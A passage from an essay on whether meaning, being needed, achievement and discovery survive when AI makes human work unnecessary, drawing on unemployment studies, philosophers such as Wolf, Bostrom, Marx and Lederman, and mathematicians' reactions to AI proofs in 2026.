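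Participants also reported higher wellbeing, but Kasy and Lehner found no significant change in depression or social status. Since only about twenty people in each group answered these questions, the trial could easily have missed moderate effects. It could also understate the benefits of a job, because only about half the early group were working at any given time. Compared with unemployed people in similar towns, participants largely kept their gains into later years. The trial is good evidence that a decent job helps long-term unemployed people in a rich country. Unlike the experiments in the camps, it can't show how much of the benefit came from the money.

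*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports what people did when they got money without a job attached. Researchers gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 who got $50 a month. The larger payment lowered the share of people in work by about two percentage points and cut working time by a little over an hour a week. People spent most of the extra time on leisure. In a companion paper, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second.

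Most recipients kept working, but this does not show that they valued their jobs, since few people can live on $12,000 a year and they knew the payments would stop. The trial gives some reason to doubt that people with more money and slightly more time will naturally spend that time on study or civic life, but one extra hour a week is too little to show what they would do with forty more.

### What would carry over to a world without jobs

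Most of the unemployed people in these studies had lost income, hadn't chosen to stop working, and lived among people who expected them to have a job. None of this would be true in the future that the obsolescence argument assumes, where everybody has enough money and nobody works, so it is unclear how much of the harm would remain.

In *Changing Identity*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) used German panel data to show that unemployed people become substantially more satisfied with their lives when they reach retirement. People who retire from a job show little change on average. Little else changes for the unemployed when they retire, since they gain no job, colleagues or added structure to their week, but they are no longer failing to do something that society expects of them. Ponomarenko, Leist and Chauvel (2019) found a similar pattern in other European countries, where unemployed people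 who retired caught up with those who had retired from work.

Other evidence also suggests that expectations matter. *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (Clark, 2003) found in British data that being out of work hurts people less when more of those around them are out of work too. In Gramatneusiedl, the people still waiting for their guaranteed jobs already reported higher wellbeing and status than unemployed people in other towns. They had begun their training, so they may have stopped thinking of themselves as unemployed before they did any work. The comparison is shaky, though, because only about a third of the people approached in the other towns answered the survey.

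Expectations don't fully explain why people suffer without work, because people also fared badly in places where almost nobody worked. They did in Marienthal, and 78% of the refugees in the first Rohingya study screened positive for depression. Other hardships may explain some of their distress. The refugees had survived mass killing and lost their homes, the villagers were struggling to buy food, and neither group had chosen to be idle. But the randomly assigned jobs raised the refugees' wellbeing much more than money did, even though having no job was entirely normal there.

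One explanation is that expectations persist after the conditions that produced them are gone. In the camps, where hardly anyone could find a job, 71% of men and 59% of women still told Hsu and colleagues that if only one spouse could have six months' work, it should be the husband. A man can feel that he is failing as a provider even when none of his neighbours can provide either. If so, losing work would be hardest for people who grew up expecting to have it, as Keynes and Scripter also thought.

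The same study suggests that such expectations can shift quickly. Fifteen months after the six-week jobs had ended, the researchers offered each couple one more week of paid work. Husbands whose wives had held the earlier jobs were 25.8 percentage points more likely to want their wives to take it than husbands who had held those jobs themselves. Part of this difference may come from a feeling that whoever did the job last time should do it again. But the husbands whose wives had worked were also less likely to think that a wife's employment causes tension at home, so their views on wives working had apparently changed more broadly.

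Retirement is probably the closest thing people have now to a secure, respectable life without a job. O'Neill and colleagues offer retirees as evidence that people whose identity doesn't depend on employment turn to community, care, learning and civic life. That is encouraging about shallow redundancy, where only the jobs have gone, but it is weaker evidence about deep redundancy. Other people still need a retired woman who looks after her grandchildren while their parents work and runs the accounts of a local charity. She may also feel that she has earned her rest, which someone born into a world without work could hardly feel.

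The unemployment figures therefore probably overstate how unhappy people would be if everyone stopped working on comfortable terms. Multiplying 0.7 points by the number of workers in the world would be the wrong way to estimate the harm of obsolescence. A loss can also fail to show up in the figures, since someone who no longer contributed anything to others might report the same life satisfaction as before. The evidence supports Danaher more than it first appears to, since much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from poverty and social expectation rather than from the lack of a job as such. But it doesn't show that people can do without being useful, because almost everyone in these studies was still useful to someone.

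### Whether AI is reaching the tasks people value

People could lose some of the benefits of work long before they lose their jobs, if AI takes over the best parts. O'Neill and colleagues' comparison of occupations suggested that machines were no longer affecting only the least satisfying jobs. But each occupation includes both more and less satisfying tasks. One nurse surveyed for Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues' *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (2026) found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording patients' vital signs less meaningful. Whether AI makes her work better or worse depends on which of these tasks it takes over.

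Ghia and colleagues asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks they knew well. The workers rated how pointless each task felt, for example whether anything important would change if they stopped doing it, and how much they wanted an AI to do it entirely. The more pointless a task felt, the more they wanted to automate it. An increase of one standard deviation in pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in the wish to automate, on a five-point scale. Workers also expected AI to need less human help with more pointless tasks. Processing loan applications scored high on pointlessness, while planning a fundraising event scored low.

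Workers may not get the division of labour they want. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from the same survey to compare tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up with tasks it was less likely to affect. Workers associated the tasks more exposed to AI with greater happiness and more freedom in how to do them. The less exposed tasks involved more emotional awareness, in-person contact and relationship building. For example, an art director's first sketch of a layout is an exposed task, while counselling a student through personal and academic trouble is much less exposed.

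Ranjit and colleagues had a language model imitate workers' ratings so that they could cover 10,131 tasks across the economy. They also reported that exposed tasks call for more creativity, but of the seven differences, this was the only one that disappeared when they repeated the analysis with human ratings alone. The claim that AI threatens creative tasks therefore depends on the model's estimates of what workers would say. The findings about happiness and freedom are more reliable, though the researchers treated a gap of only a tenth of a point on the five-point scale as large enough to count. They estimated exposure from patents, which may be a poor guide to what the AI systems of late 2026 can do.

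Exposure also doesn't always mean loss. An actuary may be glad to have a machine build her probability tables so that she can spend longer interpreting them. But Ranjit and colleagues describe a marketing specialist who used to start from her own ideas and now edits campaigns that an AI has drafted. She still has her salary, colleagues and title, and the campaigns may be better than before, but she achieves less excellence because the AI now does the part that took the most skill.

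## Being needed and the meaning of a life

Nearly all the people in the unemployment studies were still useful to a spouse, a child or a neighbour. Nobody has been able to study people whom no one needs. Such people might feel content, so to decide whether they were missing something, one has to ask what makes a life meaningful.

### What the theories of meaning imply

Subjectivists hold that a life gets its meaning from the attitudes of the person living it. *Objectivism, Hybridism, and Subjectivism about Meaning in Life* defines the purest version as the view that caring about something in a suitable way is enough for it to add meaning to your life. Suppose machines take over all the important work on a hospital ward, and a nurse who loves her patients keeps plumping their pillows with the same devotion. On this view, her life is as meaningful as before.

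Other subjectivists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think a person's life is more meaningful the more she achieves the goals she ranks highly. If the nurse's goal is to relieve pain that would otherwise continue, she can't achieve it by plumping pillows, so her life has lost meaning by her own standards. Her life would regain meaning if she came to care about something she could still do. On this view, obsolescence harms only people who want others to need them, and a generation that grew up without that wish would escape the harm.

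Many philosophers are suspicious of subjectivism because it implies that a drug that removed the wish would work just as well. Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, discusses Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll a stone uphill forever, though it rolled back down each time. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods took pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that made him love rolling stones above all else. Taylor thought this would make his existence exceptionally good. Wolf thinks something is still missing, because nothing ever comes of Sisyphus's efforts. He may even be worse off in one respect, since he must now be either deluded about stone rolling or too dull to notice that it is futile. If she is right, a superintelligence couldn't make up for the loss of useful work by making people feel that useless work mattered.

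Objectivists hold that some things add meaning to a life whether or not the person cares about them. Some objectivists think this meaning comes from improving the world. People could hardly do that if machines would have made the same improvements without them, so on this theory obsolescence would remove almost all the meaning people get from helping. Thaddeus Metz has a less demanding theory. He thinks generosity, enquiry and creativity make a life meaningful because each directs a person's reason towards the fundamental conditions of human existence, which are responsible for much else in human life. A doctor working on a vaccine, for example, is concerned with health, on which most other human activities depend.

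Bostrom concedes that even on Metz's theory, life in a deeply redundant world would lack an ingredient of meaning, because people there wouldn't produce anything of value. But they could still love and appreciate the good things around them, and would have better opportunities to do so than people have now. He asks why that isn't enough. In a review, Hammerton notes that Bostrom has his own theory on which it can be enough, but doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

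Wolf combines the subjective and objective views. She thinks people's lives are meaningful when they love things that are worth loving and engage with them actively. To show that usefulness alone doesn't give a life meaning, she supposes that Sisyphus's stone scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village. If he doesn't care about the village, Wolf sees no reason to call his life more meaningful. Many real workers are in a similar position, such as someone on an assembly line who knows the product is valuable but can't take pride in making it.

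On Wolf's theory, people can also find meaning in things that don't need them. Philosophy and basketball are worth loving, and a person can engage with something valuable by creating or honouring it as well as by protecting it. If people were no longer needed, they would therefore lose some ways of living meaningfully, but not all of them. But Wolf thinks meaning takes more than recognising that something is valuable and feeling good about it, so on her view appreciation alone would not make the lives of Bostrom's utopians meaningful.

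The two versions of Sisyphus count against theories on which only feelings matter and theories on which only results matter. Wolf's theory can account for both versions. But it doesn't settle whether being needed is valuable for its own sake, because two people might engage equally actively with what they love even if only one of them is needed.

### The case for being needed

In his 1844 notes on the economist James Mill, Karl Marx gave one of the most ambitious arguments for the value of meeting other people's needs. He begins with people who make things to exchange them. A baker bakes more bread than she can eat because she wants something in return. Her customer's hunger matters to her only if he can pay, and it gives her power over him. Each treats the other as a means, and Marx calls the arrangement "mutual plundering".

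He then supposes that people had produced things "as human beings". A joiner who made you a chair in this spirit would express her own character in it and enjoy seeing the result. When you sat in it, she would enjoy knowing that her work had met a human need. You would feel that she was a necessary part of yourself, and she would know that she was confirmed "both in your thought and your love". In all this she would realise her own nature, which Marx believed to be communal. You would make things for her in the same spirit.

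If machines made better chairs, a joiner could still express herself in hers, but it is less clear whether she could still have the pleasure of meeting a need. Marx requires only that her work should meet your need, not that you would have had nowhere to sit without her. A town with ten joiners could always have managed with nine, but it depended on the trade as a whole, and after automation it no longer would. It would be hardest of all for you to feel that the joiner was a necessary part of yourself, since you would be just as comfortable if she had never made a chair. Lederman accordingly takes the notebooks to imply that people could never fully realise their nature once needed work had ended.

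This is not a defence of most existing jobs. Marx thought that people who work to earn a living experience their work as forced and even hateful. To remind pessimists how bad most work is, Lederman tells the story of Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. Luo gave up looking, cycled to Tibet and wrote a post in praise of "lying flat" that went viral in 2021. Marx could have agreed with Luo about the factory. But he valued working for other people without having to do it to survive, and few people have ever had the chance. A superintelligence whose benefits everyone shared would free people from working to survive, but it would also meet the needs that they might then have chosen to meet for each other.

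Alquist, the builder in Čapek's play, found something good in service, but he also saw virtue in "toil and weariness". The case for service is stronger without the toil, because it depends on being needed. If a hospital buys a hoist for lifting patients, a nurse's back stops hurting, but the patients still need her and she helps them as much as ever.

One way to test whether being needed matters for its own sake is to imagine a woman who cooks for a housebound neighbour for ten years, then learns that an excellent cook lived in his house all along and would have made him a better dinner every night. He never lied about this, because she never asked. He liked her visits, and she liked cooking. She would probably still feel that her cooking had been worth less than she thought, although every evening had been as pleasant as she remembers. If her disappointment is reasonable, she valued meeting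 his need as well as the pleasure of cooking and his company.

### Lederman's reply

Lederman thinks service makes the helper's own life go better, but he dismisses laments about its disappearance as "misplaced machismo". He suspects that he and Marx were drawn to such laments because of the professional culture they came from. He also calls people narcissistic if they regret the end of others' suffering because they want to be heroes.

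The point about upbringing is the weaker of the two. People brought up to value service may be right to value it, and the same upbringing could explain why Lederman finds it so clear that service is good in itself. At most, the point gives him a reason to suspect that professionals exaggerate how much work matters.

The charge of narcissism is harder to answer, but it is easy to take too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a suggestion that some lives, such as Nelson Mandela's, have been meaningful because the person fought injustice. It would be monstrous to wish that apartheid had lasted longer so that more South Africans could have lives like his. But his struggle may still have given his life a kind of meaning that someone born into a just country cannot find. People can lose something when a need ends, even if they are glad it ended.

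Lederman's reply is therefore a good objection to people who want others to go on needing help, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost when that need ends. Lederman thinks everyone should agree that something of value would be lost, but that something else could make up for it.

Philosophers have similarly concluded that immortal people couldn't give their lives meaning by saving one another from death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a possible drawback of living forever, but probably not one that would rule out a meaningful life.

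Someone could go further than Lederman and deny that anything is lost. Forgiveness is good, but a couple who never wrong each other don't seem to miss out by having nothing to forgive. If service is good only as a remedy for something bad, people in a world with nothing to remedy might not be missing out either.

This comparison suits emergency surgery better than baking. People who want bread for breakfast are not suffering, and they will still want it after machines take over the bakery. Children will still need to learn to read. In such cases the need continues after the person's part in meeting it ends. A baker who wants to keep baking for her village is not wishing suffering on anyone. At worst, she wants her neighbours to eat slightly worse bread, and whether that is selfish depends on how much worse it is and whether they get anything else from her.

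### A firefighter, a parent and a friend

Suppose a town replaces all its buildings with ones that can't burn. A firefighter with twenty years' experience keeps her salary but will never fight another fire. If she hopes for one, Lederman's charge of narcissism is fair. If she took the job because she cared about the people in the town, she now has what she wanted, because they are safe. Wolf would say she acted for "reasons of love", which come from the good of the people or things one loves rather than from duty or self-interest. The more she acted for such reasons, the less she has to object to in the new buildings.

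But suppose a recruit, as brave and well trained as she is, joins the fire service a week after the last of the old buildings comes down. He will never carry anyone out of a burning house. His career will be more comfortable, but hers seems more meaningful. It would still be wrong to leave one street flammable for his sake, so Lederman is right about what the town should do, even though the recruit has missed something.

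The recruit can't get it back by trying hard. The philosophers Knell and Rüther argue in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* that an intention can give a life meaning only if the person sees a realistic chance of succeeding. The recruit could patrol the streets with a hose every night, but he knows that the buildings can't burn, so he can't sensibly intend to save anyone from a fire.

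Perhaps people could create needs for one another on purpose. Astral Codex Ten's review of *Deep Utopia* describes a scheme in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber can then rescue someone from sadness, and the person who made the pledge has done some good by giving the climber a purpose. The reviewer finds this "a little gimmicky". The sadness would be real but would exist only so that someone could relieve it, so a climber who cared about the other person would ask her to drop the pledge.

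A child's need for care, unlike a fire, is nothing to regret, and better technology wouldn't remove it. Bostrom imagines that a superintelligence could build a perfect substitute for a parent. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes his conclusion that you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". The machine could have whichever faults were good for the child, and Arena Magazine describes it as "flawed in all the right ways", so it doesn't help to object that children learn from their parents' faults. As Lederman retells the case, if you would snap at your child and the robot wouldn't, it would be selfish of you to get in its way.

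Wolf's account of love makes this conclusion harder to avoid. She points out that people who love something don't always know what is good for it, and may spoil their children or overwater their plants. If a father gets up at night for the sake of his crying baby, and a robot would comfort the baby better, then concern for the baby seems to give him a reason to stay in bed and let the robot go.

Lederman isn't sure that Bostrom is right. Some needs that parents meet are small compared with a deadly disease, and the value people get from helping one another might outweigh the benefit of a robot's better help. Wolf mentions staying up all night to sew wings for her daughter's butterfly costume. If a machine could make better wings in a minute, the daughter would lose very little by wearing her mother's.

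This defence depends on who benefits from the sewing. If only the mother does, she is giving her daughter a worse costume for the sake of her own sense of purpose, which is a mild case of the narcissism Lederman complains about. If the daughter is also pleased that her mother made the wings, she gets something the machine couldn't give her, so she did need her mother.

Small harms can also add up. One bad-tempered bedtime hardly matters, but a child has more than six thousand bedtimes before turning eighteen, so Lederman's doubt is more convincing about a single evening than about a whole childhood. But parents could read the story themselves on most nights and let the robot do it when they were too tired to be kind. They would keep up the relationship, which Bostrom himself values, while doing much less of the work.

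Cuthbertson mentions a child's drawing for her parents as one thing an AI couldn't do better. A machine could draw a far better horse than a four-year-old can, but her parents want the drawing because she made it. They have no practical use for it, and they wouldn't trade it for a better one.

Friends can value each other in the same way. A man who fixes his oldest friend's computer is useful to her, but any machine that fixed it equally well could replace him. If he also matters to her, she wants to see him in particular, and no substitute can satisfy that wish.

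Wolf's example of visiting her brother in hospital shows that people can already matter without being of much practical use. She spends a depressing hour in a cramped room with him while he is irritable and in pain. Doctors and nurses are treating him. But a more cheerful visitor couldn't take her place, because her brother would still not have seen his sister.

In a sense he needs her, since he would go without something if she stayed away. People could still need one another in this way after machines take over every practical task. According to Cuthbertson, Bostrom thinks that caring for someone you love and making a gift by hand could still give people a purpose. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. A robot could store every fact about her life and still not grant her wish, because it isn't one of her descendants.

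Some people who say they want to be needed may really want to matter to someone. One person Lederman sent his essay to seemed to think him "a bit of an alien" for not realising that caring relationships with family and friends are the only real source of meaning in life. If that reader is right, people could become useless in every practical way and lose very little.

But mattering to someone isn't open to everyone in the way that being useful is. Consider a nurse who looks after thirty patients a day and goes home to an empty flat. Her patients need a good nurse, but not her in particular. Her work lets her do something important for strangers who haven't chosen her and may not like her. If machines take over the ward, she will no longer be useful to the patients, and she still won't matter to anyone at home. She will have more time to make friends, but that also depends on other people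 wanting her friendship.

Philosophers also disagree about whether mattering to someone gives your life meaning if you do nothing yourself. Most objective theories require a person to act or choose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers now think being loved can add meaning. The disagreement hardly affects the two old friends, because each can actively love the other, as Wolf's theory requires. It matters more for someone who can no longer do much for anybody, such as a very old man whose family adores him.

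### Enough meaning without jobs

Knell and Rüther hold that a life without wage work loses some sources of meaning but can still be meaningful enough. One source that would remain, in their view, is caring for and teaching other people. They assume that machines won't be conscious or have real empathy, and so can't adequately replace people in nursing, childcare or therapy. A society that had automated everything else would have the resources to expand these services and divide the work into part-time jobs open to everyone.

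That proposal would suit the nurse with the empty flat, but it works only as long as people are better carers than machines or patients insist on having a human. It would help if most jobs were lost, but much less under deep redundancy, in which machines would also provide better care.

Their other source of meaning is the study of science and art that others, including machines, have produced, which people could pursue without being needed by anyone. Wolf would object if this meant only admiring a theory or a symphony from a distance. Knell and Rüther reply that understanding either one takes real effort, and that people already think of study as meaningful. They also suspect that modern Western culture overemphasizes striving, and point to the older ideal of a contemplative life, which they trace to Aristotle.

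Someone who spends a winter working through a difficult proof is hardly passive, which makes Bostrom's suggestion about appreciating the good more plausible. But she isn't meeting anyone else's need, so study gives her a different kind of meaning than service did. It could compensate her for the loss of service without replacing it.

Having "enough" meaning is also compatible with large differences between people. Knell and Rüther accept that those with little talent for caring or teaching, and little interest in science or art, would find less meaning than others. This might include a man who was good at mending boilers and liked being the person his neighbours called when theirs broke.

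## Achievement and discovery when machines do them better

A man who mends his neighbours' boilers may value more than being needed. If he spends a Sunday tracing a fault that two other people have given up on, he can be proud of finding it, whoever owns the boiler. A machine that found the fault in seconds would make him less useful, but it is less obvious that it would take away his achievement. The second premise of the obsolescence argument is that some important goods depend on effort being necessary. This is true of achievement only if a feat is worth less when nobody needs a human to perform it.

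### What counts as an achievement

The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product can be a thing, such as a novel, or a state of affairs, such as standing on a summit. The process must be difficult, so climbing Everest is an achievement but flying to the top by helicopter isn't. Difficulty depends on the person, so a man with one arm achieves something when he ties his shoelaces, though most people don't. The competence condition excludes people who struggle towards a goal without really understanding what they are doing. An achievement can still involve luck, which played a large part in the development of penicillin.

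Bradford thinks an achievement can be valuable even if its product isn't. Crossing a finishing line does nobody any good in itself, but running a marathon in record time is a great achievement. She thinks difficulty is good because it exercises the will. She counts the will, like reason, among the characteristic human capacities that are good to exercise. If the product is valuable too, as a cure for cancer would be, the achievement is worth more.

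An achievement can have this value even if nobody needs it. Bradford considers the objection that her theory would make washing all your clothes with a washboard a valuable achievement. She answers that people choose to do things like this all the time, as when they bake bread although they could easily buy better. The usual reason not to use a washboard is that you could be achieving something more valuable. On her theory, the second premise is therefore mostly false of achievement. If a superintelligence could prove every theorem, a woman who proved one by herself would still have competently done something difficult. She could lose only the extra credit for giving the world something it would otherwise have lacked.

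That extra credit may matter more than Bradford's examples suggest. Lederman tells the story of William Shanks, who in 1873 calculated π by hand to 707 digits, of which the first 526 were correct. Shanks later spent years on a table of the reciprocals of the prime numbers up to 110,000. By the 1940s a machine could have produced it in a day. Someone who compiled the same table by hand now would find it just as hard as Shanks did, but most people would think it a strange way to spend a life. If they are right, a pointless achievement can be worth much less than a useful one that is equally difficult.

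Some philosophers doubt that difficulty matters as much as Bradford thinks. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, discusses another philosopher's example of a brother and sister in Elizabethan England, both gifted poets. The brother gets every chance to develop his talent and becomes famous. The sister has to write between household chores, and her poems are worse. If difficulty is what counts, her struggle should make up for at least some of the flaws in her poems. But it seems more natural to say that her society wronged her by keeping her from writing better ones. Karlan also imagines a violinist who springs into existence with a virtuoso's skill and three seconds later plays a very difficult concerto perfectly. He thinks this would be a real achievement, even though the violinist has never struggled.

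If easy achievements can be valuable, it matters less that AI will make many things easier. Karlan adds that most human skills are far from their limit. A Go player with an AI tutor will reach today's standard sooner, and can then go on to play better than anyone does today.

### The achievement gap

John Danaher, who welcomes the end of work, has also argued with the philosopher Sven Nyholm that automation can reduce people's chances to achieve things even when they keep their jobs. They call this loss an "achievement gap". Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, explains that they judge an achievement by the value of what the worker produces, how much she contributes to producing it, what she sacrifices for it, and whether she does it voluntarily. They think automation can reduce all of these except voluntariness.

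Danaher and Nyholm give the example of an Amazon warehouse worker who collects customers' orders along a route planned by an algorithm. She may walk as far as she did before, but she no longer has to work out where to go, and she doesn't dare leave the route in case that slows her down. They distinguish her from people who supervise or maintain machines. An engineer who designs a car and leaves robots to build it still does the creative part, whereas a worker who assembles a car designed by an algorithm does not.

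Scripter objects that Danaher and Nyholm could be making either of two claims. The first, that automation closes off some achievements, is hardly in doubt. The second is that automation leaves people with fewer chances overall to achieve things at work. That claim requires evidence that automation removes more of these chances than it creates, and Scripter thinks nobody has provided it. He also finds warehouse work an odd example of a threatened achievement, because he thinks workers who take orders from machines mainly lose autonomy.

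It can be hard to tell whether a person working with AI has achieved something. *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) mentions Shanmu Jin, a medical resident in China who used ChatGPT to solve Crouzeix's conjecture, a problem that had defeated professional mathematicians for decades. On Bradford's definition, the credit due to Jin depends on who did the difficult part. Someone who typed in the problem and received a proof would be like the passenger in the helicopter, while someone who spent months suggesting approaches and catching the model's mistakes would be more like a climber with good equipment. Either way, people outside the profession can now take part in work that used to require a doctorate, which supports Scripter's point that automation creates opportunities as well as removing them.

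His objection is weaker against a superintelligence. New kinds of work can make up for the old only if people do some part of them better than machines. If machines do all of it better, a person's contribution no longer improves the result, and the larger claim becomes true of paid work. People could still climb mountains and write novels in their own time, but it is unclear whether those achievements would be worth as much as before.

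### Carrying on anyway

*All Play and No Work?* (2025), an article in the Journal of Ethics, argues that automating work people value for its own sake, such as science, philosophy and art, poses a harder problem than automating work that is only a means to an end. A toll collector replaced by a machine can look for something better to do, but if machines also take over scientific research, she loses one of the better things she might have hoped to do.

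The article describes two ways AI could do this damage. People would have less incentive to do such work, which could lead to "a great deskilling of humanity". Even if they kept doing it, the mere existence of AI systems that could do it more efficiently would undermine its meaning and value. The article rejects the idea that people should turn to games instead, and treats the threat as a reason to slow AI development.

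The second claim is more surprising, because it means that events elsewhere can affect the value of something good for its own sake. This is possible because some activities are good partly because of what they aim at. A detective who works out who committed a murder has done something admirable. If the murderer had already confessed on the front page of the newspaper, the detective could still work out the right answer from the evidence with the same skill, but her investigation would be an exercise. A physicist who could get the answer from a machine in a minute would be in much the same position.

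This is more convincing about research than about art. A theorem needs proving only once, so a machine's proof can make a human one superfluous. But people can read more than one novel, so a machine's novel doesn't make a woman's novel about her own childhood superfluous. She might still struggle to find readers, and Lederman expects that in a world of superintelligence no human would be among the great writers of the day. But novelists have always risked losing readers to better writers, and that doesn't make their writing pointless.

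*Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model of how a machine might reduce the value of work before it replaces anyone. A developer who demonstrates a machine in public can make human work less meaningful and so less able to compete with the machine. For example, a translator may accept low pay because she loves her work. If a demonstration convinces her that a machine could do it just as well, she may want more money to continue, and publishers will then pay more for the machine. In the model, a better machine improves what customers get, whereas publicity by itself only weakens human work. Developers in the model may also have reason to favour meaningful, low-paid tasks. The model is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large these effects are, but it explains how a company could profit from an invention that leaves people worse off overall.

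### The aliens who found penicillin

A scientist who dreads machines making all the discoveries might fear losing any of several things. She may want to be the first to discover something, or to be better at discovery than anyone else. She may want people to need her for a result they would otherwise get later or never. Or she may want to understand for herself what is discovered.

Lederman grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life, and he was afraid that machines would use them up, since nobody can be the first to see a place that someone else has already seen. He changed his mind after imagining that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming did. He thinks that learning this wouldn't lead anyone to conclude that Fleming's life had been worse than it seemed. The aliens' discovery did nothing for the thousands or perhaps millions of people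 whom Fleming's work saved from dying of infections. Lederman concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

Lederman's example tests how much being first matters, because Fleming loses that and keeps nearly everything else. But since he keeps so much, the example doesn't show what obsolescence would be like. Suppose instead that the aliens had landed a few years before Fleming noticed his mould and had stocked every pharmacy with penicillin. He could have made the same observation with as much skill and delight, but nobody would have been alive because of him. His life would then seem to have lost something important. A superintelligence would be like the aliens who landed, so the example gives scientists a reason to accept coming second, but much less reason to accept being unnecessary.

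Someone might object that being first does matter, but only among people who know of one another. The explorer Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to arrive "without the reward of priority". He had made a terrible journey and dragged his own sledges for much of it, so by Bradford's definition he had achieved a great deal. But Amundsen would bring home the news and get the glory. If Amundsen's party had vanished on the way back, the world would have learned something new from Scott's journey. So being first seems to matter mainly because it is usually how a person gives others something new and wins recognition for it.

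Most discoveries, though, would soon have been made by someone else. Without Scott, people would still have learned that the South Pole could be reached. Without Amundsen, they would have learned it about a month later, provided that Scott survived the journey back. Other mathematicians would have proved many theorems within a few years if the people who first proved them had chosen different careers. A superintelligence would let humanity do without all its mathematicians at once, rather than just any one of them.

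### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026 mathematicians began to experience some of this. *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) describes their main international congress that July, held days after Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with an equation short enough to fit in a tweet. Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the audience that AI had created a crisis in their values and that they should ask why they did mathematics.

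On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered million-dollar prizes. The problem is whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth, and follows the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, must stay smooth. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the solution, which constructs a flow that does not stay smooth.

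Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who didn't expect that he would "ever again prove a theorem because I'm actually needed to prove it". He also called human mathematicians "dethroned" as the main provers of theorems on Earth. The second remark is about no longer being the best, but the first describes the loss that concerns the obsolescence argument. Aaronson can still prove theorems, and they will be as hard to prove as ever, but he thinks nobody will need him to do it.

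Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Their main complaint was about understanding. Solving a famous problem, they wrote, used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until a student could learn it from a textbook. Teachers also set problems to develop students' skills. If machines produce answers ever faster, mathematicians could know more true statements but understand less about why they are true.

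This complaint differs from Aaronson's and gives the obsolescence argument less support. People still have to understand a theorem for themselves after a machine has proved it, so a mathematician who cares only about understanding could welcome a machine that proved theorems and explained them well. The medallists worry that people won't do the work that understanding takes if they can get the answer without it. Klainerman, a mathematician who is otherwise optimistic, thinks this could happen to doctoral students, who normally learn by extending other people's results and can now ask an AI to do much of that for them. The danger is real, but universities could reduce it by changing how they train and examine students, whereas no change in training would make Aaronson needed again.

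Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects to treating understanding as the one proper goal of mathematics. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, but others, including Gowers, try to understand in order to solve problems, and he doesn't want to tell them that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, many mathematicians have lost something they reasonably cared about, even if machines leave human understanding untouched.

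Gowers also recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about eleven. He started with cubes, hoping to see why the difference between one cube and the next is never itself a cube. The first five cubes are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, and the differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and he noticed that they go up by 6 each time. After further experiments, he found that if you start with the nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually get the same number over and over, n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

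Gowers never proved the theorem, but when he later met difference sequences in his lessons, he understood them much better because he had found them himself. He got none of the other things a discoverer may want. He wasn't the first to find them, he wasn't the best mathematician in the world, and nobody needed his result. Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years before.

However, he was "blissfully ignorant" of Euler's proof. A child with access to a superintelligence would know that she could have the answer at once, and she might not spend happy hours subtracting cubes. But children do puzzles with the answers printed at the back of the book. The story shows that people can learn a great deal from solving problems that others have already solved, but it doesn't show how many people would choose to do so.

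Gowers has himself lost one of the main reasons for his research. His group in Cambridge was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how humans prove them, but language models learned to do it without the group's insights. He still thinks it would be interesting and valuable to know how humans find proofs.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a less sympathetic reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who works on AI at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians have long relied on results they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He accepts that AI will disrupt a system that gives prizes to whoever solves a hard problem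 first, but argues that nobody mourns the fact that satellites now find a ship's longitude, which was once a great scientific challenge too.

The comparison holds for people who use a result. Sailors lost nothing when navigation became easy, and patients will lose nothing if machines find their medicines. But Nguyen leaves out people who would have liked to solve the longitude problem themselves. They had other problems to turn to, so they didn't mourn, but a superintelligence might solve those problems first as well.

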